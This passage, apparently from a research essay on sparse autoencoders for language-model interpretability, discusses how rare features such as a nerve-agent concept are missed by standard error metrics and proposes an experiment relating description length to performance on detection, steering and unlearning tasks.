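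Common ways of checking features also miss rare ones. In the 500,000-token sample that Braun and colleagues used to count live features, the nerve-agent feature would have a 61% chance of counting as dead. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's interpretability score by how often the feature is active, so that thousands of clear features don't obscure a few very frequent, unreadable ones. This makes sense for understanding typical text, but it would give the nerve-agent feature a weight of only one in 65 million.

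One remedy is to give the task its own share of the error:

$$\delta_w = (1-w)\,\delta_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,\delta_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average error on ordinary text, $\delta_{\text{task}}$ is the average error on tokens where the nerve-agent feature should be active, and $w$ is the weight on the task. Suppose both errors are 7% when the dictionary has the feature, and the task error is 12% when it doesn't.

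| Weight on the task | Error with the feature | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary average) | 7% | 7.000005% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 9.5% |

With a weight of 0.1 and a tolerance of 7.2%, a dictionary without the feature fails. This weight makes each relevant token count about 111,000 times as much as an ordinary one. A user can apply the weight only when judging finished SAEs, or also during training by adding more text on the topic. Either way, it seems best to keep computing the rate on ordinary text, because if a tenth of the inputs were about nerve agents, the feature would seem to take only 3.3 bits to report instead of 20.

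A distortion measure that weights tokens still counts errors in every direction equally. A readout-based distortion like Deshpande's is more specific because it measures whether a classifier for nerve agents still works on the reconstruction.

All of this requires knowing which concepts matter, so it can't protect features for behavior that nobody has anticipated. Listing the tokens with the largest errors might help, but a missing feature may not stand out there. For example, if it causes a 12% error on one token, that error is unremarkable when errors on ordinary tokens often range from 3% to 15%.

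### How to test description length directly

No published study appears to have checked whether SAEs with shorter description lengths do better at detection, steering, unlearning or auditing. Assogba and colleagues came closest by comparing 13 SAEs, but they looked at L0 and error separately. A proper test looks feasible with public models.

The SAEs should all be trained on the same layer of the same language model, for example a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Three widths, five levels of L0, four designs and three random seeds give 180 SAEs. Wang and colleagues trained 30 SAEs with 16,384 features each on this model in about 17 hours on two GPUs. At that rate, 180 would take roughly 100 hours, and somewhat more if some are wider.

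Every SAE needs a description length, in bits, at the same error tolerance. One way to get this is to add the bits needed to correct each SAE's remaining error, as Fel and colleagues do. The tolerance should then be strict enough that every SAE needs some correction. The count should use measured feature frequencies, because a count based only on width and L0 would give the same feature-code length to every SAE with the same width and L0.

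The researchers should fix the tolerance and all other settings on one group of tasks and report results on another. Detecting harmful intent in prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks is a good candidate for the second group, because the reconstructions in Smith and colleagues' study failed there. Other candidates are rare concepts, steering, unlearning and a search for behavior planted in the model. For steering, the researchers should use the same rule to choose features in every SAE, since the choice of features can matter more than the SAE. Chanin found that it is hard to tell good SAEs of similar quality apart with sparse probing, so the collection of SAEs should also include some mediocre ones.

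Each task needs a simple baseline method. For detection, this is a linear probe trained on the raw activations with the same labels. A ranking of SAEs is less useful if the best of them still performs far worse than the probe. SAEs with random parts should also go through the whole procedure, with the randomness in the part the task relies on. For steering, a suitable control is the frozen random decoder from Korznikov and colleagues. Detection relies on the encoder, so a better control there is their SAE whose encoder directions stayed random while training adjusted only the decoder and the activation thresholds. A copy of the language model with random weights, like those of Heap and colleagues, would show how much of each result depends on anything the model learned.

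It is better to compute Kendall's $\tau$ between description length and task results within each of the 15 combinations of width and L0, and then average, than to compute a single correlation over all 180 SAEs. If wider SAEs had longer descriptions and were also better at unlearning, the single correlation would make long descriptions seem to help even if only width mattered. By chance alone, $\tau$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 within a group of 12 SAEs, and the average over 15 groups would have one of about 0.06. An average correlation stronger than about 0.12 would then be hard to attribute to chance, though the real threshold is higher because three runs of the same design are not fully independent.

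The same calculation should also be run with reconstruction error in place of description length. Within a group, the SAEs have the same width and about the same L0, so their description lengths differ mainly in how unevenly the features are active and in the correction bits, which depend on the error. If error predicts the task results just as well, counting bits adds nothing for these uses. If description length predicts them better, comparing SAEs that also have nearly equal error would test whether the feature frequencies account for the difference.
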